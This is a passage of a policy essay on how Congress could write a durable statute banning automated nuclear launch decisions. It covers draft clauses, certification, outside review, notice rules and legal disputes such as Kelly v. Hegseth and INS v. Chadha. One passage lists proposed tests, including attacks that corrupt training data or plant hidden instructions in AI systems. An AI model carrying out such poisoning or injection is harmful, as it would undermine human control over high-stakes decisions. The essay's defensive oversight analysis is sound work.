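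The administration can also remove people who object. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". The month before, Trump had fired the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates whistleblower complaints. Federal law protects civilian employees who refuse to break the law and service members who report violations to Congress. But officials can revoke a security clearance with little court review, and a program manager without a clearance cannot work on NC3.

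### The video about illegal orders

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the military or the CIA, released a video addressed to service members. They included Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, who both proposed limits on military AI the next year. "You can refuse illegal orders," Kelly said. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight* reports that Trump called the remarks seditious and wrote that the lawmakers should be arrested and put on trial.

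Kelly was the only one of the six whom the Pentagon could discipline, because he is a retired officer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?* Hegseth censured him in January 2026 and began proceedings that could have reduced his retirement rank and pay. An attempt to indict him before a grand jury failed. On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing him, Good Morning America reported. The judges who heard the Pentagon's appeal seemed to favor Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, but no decision from them is confirmed.

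Kelly's victory would do little for a serving officer. The ruling in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, protects a retired officer's speech but does not protect anyone who refuses an order. The opinion also describes the free-speech rights of people in the armed forces as weaker because the military needs obedience. The administration spent months trying to punish a senator for a video that restated a basic rule of military law and named no particular order. A captain or colonel who saw this happen would reasonably expect worse treatment for refusing an actual order, and would have neither a Senate seat nor Kelly's public support.

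### During a crisis

Enforcement is much more likely to work before the Pentagon deploys a system than after. GAO took ten weeks to decide the Bergdahl case. In the foreign aid dispute, a judge issued the first order 24 days after the freeze began, which is fast for a court. A GAO decision or court order that quick could interrupt a program that took a year to build. A program manager could delay the program even sooner by asking for a written legal opinion, and a few months' delay might give a committee time to learn about it.

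None of this would help in the few minutes before a launch. If a President ordered a strike based on bad advice from software, only the people on the call and those carrying out the order could question it. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified with Kehler in 2017, distinguished between a President who wakes the military to order a strike and a military that wakes the President to report an attack. In the first case, many people would have time to ask why. In the second, they would expect an order, have almost no time to question it, and rely on AI the most.

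If software could launch nuclear weapons by itself, nobody would receive a launch order they could refuse. The last chance to refuse would come when someone told a commander to activate the system, perhaps days into a crisis. The commander would have time to call a lawyer but not to bring a lawsuit. The lawyer might have an OLC opinion approving the system, and the President could replace a commander who still refused. The replacement would also need technicians and crews willing to connect the system and leave it on, so several refusals might delay activation longer than one would. A commander would find it easier to refuse if activation still required visible work, such as a new connection to the launch network, than if it required only changing a setting.

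## How a statute could be made harder to undo or evade

A later administration could wait for a yearly funding limit to expire, pay for the work with money the limit didn't cover, or describe an automatic launch as a decision the President had already made. A statute that addressed all three would need several clauses, each written to remain in force if a court or a later Congress removed another. The table gives draft wording for six clauses.

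| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | No federal officer, employee or contractor, and no member of the armed forces, may develop, buy, install, activate or operate a system to make a nuclear launch decision. No later law permits this unless it names this section. |
| Spending ban | No one may use funds from this or any other Act, for any past, present or future fiscal year, or gifts or services from any other source, for that purpose. |
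| Definition | A system makes a launch decision if it can start a nuclear launch that no authorized person ordered after learning of the events that prompted it. A change to software, settings, connections or procedures that has this effect creates such a system. |
| Certification | No one may spend money to install an NC3 upgrade that automates a step between warning and launch until the STRATCOM commander and the Pentagon's testing director certify that it cannot start a launch, and that no software change alone would let it. |
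| Notice | No change that removes or weakens a human step may take effect, and no one may spend money on it, until 60 days after the President sends Congress the text, with secret details in a classified annex. |
| Outside review | A technical team from outside the Defense Department shall test each such upgrade before installation, and again after any change to its link with the launch network, and report directly to the defense committees. |

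### The ban, the money and the definition

A statute would be harder to evade if its prohibition covered everyone who might do the work. The Coons–Reed bill addresses only the Secretary of Defense, leaving out the Energy Department's laboratories and the White House staff. Officials used a similar gap in the Iran-Contra affair. The bill would also place its ban among the rules on acquisition, but an officer working on launch procedures would be more likely to find it in Title 10's separate chapter on nuclear posture.

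The draft does not name the President. Courts generally require an express statement before they read a statute as covering the President, so the draft probably would not cover him. But a law that gave orders to the Commander in Chief would be the easiest kind for OLC to attack. The draft would still bind everyone the President needed to build or run the system.

The last sentence of the prohibition replaces the Coons–Reed ban's exception for anything "provided in another statute." A later Congress could still permit an automated launch without naming the section, but officials and judges would have good reason not to read a vague line of a budget bill as doing so.

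The spending ban refers to every fiscal year because "this or any other Act" alone would cover only one. It mentions gifts and services so that a company could not supply the software for free. The ban would also stop some useful research. A laboratory might want to build a simulated "dead hand" to learn how a Russian one could fail, so Congress should exempt simulations that have no link to real forces.

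The definition covers any machine that can start a launch that nobody ordered in response to known events, whether it is a simple seismic trigger or a large model, and does not mention AI. It also covers an order given in advance, because a President who orders a launch "if Washington is destroyed" does not yet know whether that will happen. A commander to whom a President has delegated authority is an authorized person, so Eisenhower's instructions would remain lawful. Software that only encodes or blocks an order would also be lawful.

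Existing proposals are weakest on software changes. Under the Coons–Reed bill, a review by the Pentagon's research chief stays valid for three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant" of the system. One setting might determine whether a tool waits for an officer to confirm a message, and an engineer could honestly call the two versions similar. The bill requires tests after later changes, but largely at the discretion of the Pentagon's testing director. Gillibrand's bill requires notice only before the "initial operational deployment of a category" of high-consequence AI, so an update within the same category might need none. Her separate certification for autonomous weapons must list substantial changes to algorithms, which is a better rule, but it does not apply to nuclear decision support. The draft definition depends only on whether a change removes the person, regardless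 of how much code has changed.

None of this would prevent a rushed approval, because the President would still have ordered the launch. The outside review has to deal with that problem.

### Certification and outside review

Congress often withholds money to get a document out of the Pentagon, usually money whose loss will not hurt the forces. One section of the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would cut the Air Force Secretary's travel funding by 15% until the Air Force submits a plan for keeping its old missiles working, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Another would restrict the research chief's travel until the Pentagon delivers an independent report on missile interceptors in space. That section's heading includes the words "further limitation", which suggests that an earlier limitation did not produce the report. The Center also says that Congress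 limited travel funds in the fiscal 2022 act until the Pentagon began studies that the fiscal 2020 act had required.

So withholding travel money is a mild incentive. The draft instead withholds the money for installing the upgrade itself, which gives the Pentagon a much stronger reason to certify. Research and maintenance could continue in the meantime, but a late certification would delay equipment the military may need.

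Gillibrand's bill has the best list of what to check before an official approves a system. It includes realistic testing, a record of known limitations and failure modes, procedures for overriding the system, and monitoring after deployment. But the official only has to complete these steps "as appropriate to the application". The bill also does not clearly prevent an approval from overriding its nuclear ban, which a certification clause should do.

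The draft would also require certification that new software alone could not turn the upgrade into a launch system, which no current bill requires. To meet this requirement, engineers would probably have to keep a physical step, such as a switch or a separate terminal, between the tool that assesses an attack and the network that carries launch messages. This would cost money and add a part that could fail when a President gave a genuine order, but it would also make a later conversion slow and visible.

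Two officials would have to sign because either might be under pressure. The testing director is the natural second signatory, since both the Coons–Reed bill and the committee text give that office the job of checking that AI systems work as expected against an adversary. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. After a cut that large, the office might sign whatever it received or take a year to sign anything.

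That is a reason for a review from outside the department, and Congress has ordered such reviews before. In the fiscal 2022 act, it required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command systems and the attack-warning network. The review was modeled on a committee that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up in 1990, under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, to look for ways an unauthorized or accidental launch might happen. In the same act, Congress also ordered a study of plans for nuclear command and control. Defense Daily reported that a House subcommittee wanted the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to do the study. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes legislation, the final act assigned it to an independent research center, which was to look 10 and 30 years ahead and deliver a final report by March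 2023.

Both were one-time reviews, and a review finished in 2023 cannot cover software installed in 2029. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 24—Nuclear Posture* already requires officials to assess the safety, security and reliability of the nuclear command and control system in every even-numbered year. But these officials are responsible for the systems they assess, and up to two years could pass between a software change and the next assessment. The draft therefore ties the outside review to changes in the system.

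For the content of the tests, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* is the most useful source. It proposes three kinds:

- measuring how often a model confidently presents false information, using data close to what it would see in service
- watching how far operators defer to the system when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
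- attacking the system and its operators together, for example with corrupted training data or hidden instructions

The second kind bears on rushed approval. If trained officers in a realistic exercise accepted most of the false alarms that the software presented with confidence, Congress would know that human approval was a weak safeguard even when the law was obeyed. Testing a President this way would be harder, and few Presidents would let the testers publish the result.

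The Federation's proposal is less convincing on who should run the tests. Five defense and energy offices would write the framework, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. They know the systems best, but STRATCOM would be judging tools it had asked for. An outside team could run the same tests and report directly to Congress. Its members would need high security clearances, which the executive branch grants, so an administration could obstruct the review by delaying the clearances. If the program's funding stayed frozen until the review was complete, that delay would mainly hurt the program.

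### Notice before a policy change

The notice clause has a close precedent that already expressly binds the President. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons employment strategy of the United States* (2021), the President must report to Congress at least 60 days before implementing a nuclear employment strategy that differs from the current one, and must describe the changes to strategy, plans and options. Congress originally required the report on the day the President issued the strategy, but a 2013 law set the earlier deadline, according to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. For certain changes to nuclear weapons based in Europe, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* records that Congress doubled the notice period from 60 days to 120 in the fiscal 2022 act.

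An automatic launch option might already require a report under the first of these laws, since it would be a new option. But an administration could answer that it had changed only a procedure, not the strategy. The draft prevents that argument by covering any change that removes or weakens a human step, whatever document contains it.

Tying the duty to an event also helps protect it from being weakened over time. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Code required an annual report on plans for the nuclear stockpile and its command system. The current code requires it every two years, and a House Armed Services Committee panel's draft for fiscal 2027 contains a section on a "quadrennial" version. The annual report in the Coons–Reed bill would end in 2037. Congress cuts back routine reports because few members read them, but a notice sent only when a President weakens human control would be hard to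 overlook.

A launch rule should not copy the emergency exception in Gillibrand's bill, which allows notice after deployment, because a crisis is when a President would be tempted to switch on an automatic response. Leaving out the exception would cause a serious constitutional dispute, like the one over the waiting period for leaving the Open Skies Treaty. Barring the use of funds without advance notice, as Congress did for detainee transfers, would at least allow GAO to find a violation if a President failed to give it.

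The classified annex should go to every member of the armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees. The public part need only disclose that a human step has changed. Without that disclosure, a few members might know of the change and be unable to tell anyone.

### Why Congress cannot give a committee a veto

The statute could not take the simpler route of letting one committee block the change during the 60 days, because the Supreme Court ruled out that approach in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and immigration officials suspended his deportation. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision by a simple resolution, and the House did so. The Court held by seven votes to two that this was unconstitutional, because changing Chadha's legal rights was a legislative act, and Congress can legislate only by passing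 a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President to sign or veto. A committee is only part of one chamber, so a committee veto fails for the same reason.

The Coons–Reed bill contains one anyway. Its tenth exception would exempt a weapon system that no operator continuously monitors from the bill's rules on human judgment and review. The Secretary would first have to review the system, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify the defense committees. The exception would apply only if "no congressional defense committee has objected" within 30 days. Like the bill's other exceptions, it would not lift the ban on AI launch decisions.

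The defect might weaken the bill more than it weakens the exception. In *Chadha*, the Court struck down the veto but left in place officials' power to suspend deportations. If a court did the same here, the Secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon after giving notice and waiting 30 days, and no committee could stop it. A court could instead strike down the whole exception, on the ground that Congress would never have granted it without the veto. The second reading is better, since the veto was the only outside check, but the bill has no clause to settle the matter, and an administration's lawyers would choose the first.

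Congress has kept writing committee vetoes since 1983, and agencies often respect them informally because the same committees write their budgets. An administration determined to automate a launch would be the least likely to respect them.

Congress has two lawful alternatives. It can require notice and a waiting period, then use the time to pass a bill, which the President may veto. Or it can ban the system until both chambers and the President approve it. Gillibrand's bill does the second for autonomous weapons outside its exceptions. The Secretary would send a request with a classified annex explaining why no human-controlled system could do the job, and the Pentagon could field the weapon only after Congress enacted a joint resolution naming it. The approval would expire after three years.

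A nuclear rule should not copy that procedure without changing its fast track. Gillibrand's bill limits Senate debate on the resolution to 10 hours, so a simple majority could pass the resolution, while repealing an ordinary statute usually takes 60 votes to end debate. The fast track would make a nuclear ban easier to lift than if the bill had no approval process.

### A new President's first day

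Suppose Congress enacts all six clauses and the Pentagon later certifies and installs an AI tool that assesses attacks and drafts launch messages. Then, on 20 January 2029, a new President revokes the executive branch's human-control policy and orders the Secretary of Defense to prepare an automatic launch option for use if an attack kills the leadership.

The revocation would change very little in the first week. The policy belonged to the executive branch, but the statute would still forbid anyone to build or activate the system. If the President sent Congress the text that day, the change in policy could take effect on 21 March at the earliest. Revoking the policy without sending the text would break the notice rule. Under the law as it stood in early December 2026, officials could begin work at once, with only a statement of policy against it.

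Physical separation would matter most that week. If changing a setting were enough to let the tool send a message, a few willing technicians might make the change before any committee had met. If the certification had forced engineers to keep the tool physically separate from the launch network, the Pentagon would need equipment, contracts and people with access to secure sites to connect them. Arranging that would take weeks at least, and more people would have to agree to break the law.

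The President could lawfully seek to end the rule in the next budget by asking Congress to repeal the section in the fiscal 2030 defense act, which would require both chambers to agree. The administration might instead request money for "resilient command" without mentioning launch decisions, but that would achieve little, because the spending ban covers every year's funds and a later law would have to name the section to permit the work. Officials could not truthfully certify the upgrade, so the money to install it would stay frozen. The administration would probably then accuse Congress of holding up the modernization of missile warning. Members could answer that only the automatic option was frozen, provided the Pentagon had kept it in a separate project. If the Pentagon had combined it with the missile-warning work, Congress would be under real pressure to give way.

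If OLC then advised that the prohibition is void when an attack has killed the leadership, because the President alone directs retaliation, it would almost certainly conclude the same about the spending ban. The Pentagon could then use ordinary NC3 money. OLC might also excuse officials from the certification and the 60-day wait.

Some of the statute would probably survive even on OLC's theory. Requiring the executive branch to let outside experts test software in peacetime is very different from directing retaliation. A severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force when one part fails, would make it harder to discard the whole statute. A 2002 law generally requires the executive branch to tell Congress within 30 days when it stops applying a statute that it considers unconstitutional. Congress could also require it to hand over the legal opinion before anyone acts on it, which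 it did not do in the Open Skies dispute.

An administration with such an opinion, compliant officers and several months could still build the system. Under the statute, it would have to do so despite an explicit ban, its own testers' refusal to certify the system, and outside reviewers' reports to Congress. Stopping it would then depend on the courts, the congressional committees and the people ordered to do the work.

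### The military's objections

Commanders could object that a permanent statute removes flexibility they might need, because no one can predict how fast weapons will become and a rule written in 2027 might leave the country without a response in 2040. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) accept part of this concern about military AI in general. They write that China and Russia are adopting it at an accelerating pace and that "the strategic threat environment demands speed." Their summary describes the bill's manual override as required only until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones.

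The draft makes no exception for systems shown to be reliable, because no one can test a launch decision against real attacks. A reliability test makes much more sense for a drone, which the Pentagon can fly thousands of times. Under the ban, the military would lose only the ability to respond when no authorized person is alive and able to communicate. That loss is small as long as submarines and airborne commanders can survive a first strike. The Pentagon would have years of warning before they lost that ability, and could ask Congress to change the law in that time.

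Secrecy is a stronger objection to some clauses than to others. A reviewer's list of every human step between warning and launch would show an enemy which people and links to attack, and a report on how to deceive the software would be even more dangerous. Such details belong in the annex, and even there each additional reader adds some risk. But there is little reason to hide the existence of an automatic response, since it can deter only an enemy that knows about it. The United States already says publicly that a human makes the decision, so a public notice that this had changed would reveal a policy but no technical secrets.

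The most practical objection is that reviews cause delay. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to help early warning by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data, which could give leaders more time. A review that held up such a tool for a year might leave a President with a worse picture of an attack and make a mistaken launch more likely. Coons and Reed reply that human oversight "is not a brake on adoption" because it lets commanders adopt AI with confidence. That is plausible over several years, but any review slows the first deployment, and their bill would require one before prototyping and another before fielding.

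Congress could reduce the delay by limiting the full review to tools that connect to the launch network or draft its messages. Warning software with no such connection could go through a shorter test with a fixed deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which the Pentagon could install it. Program managers would then have their own reason to keep warning and launch systems apart. The shorter test would catch fewer errors in the warnings, and a President could still order a launch because of a mistaken warning.
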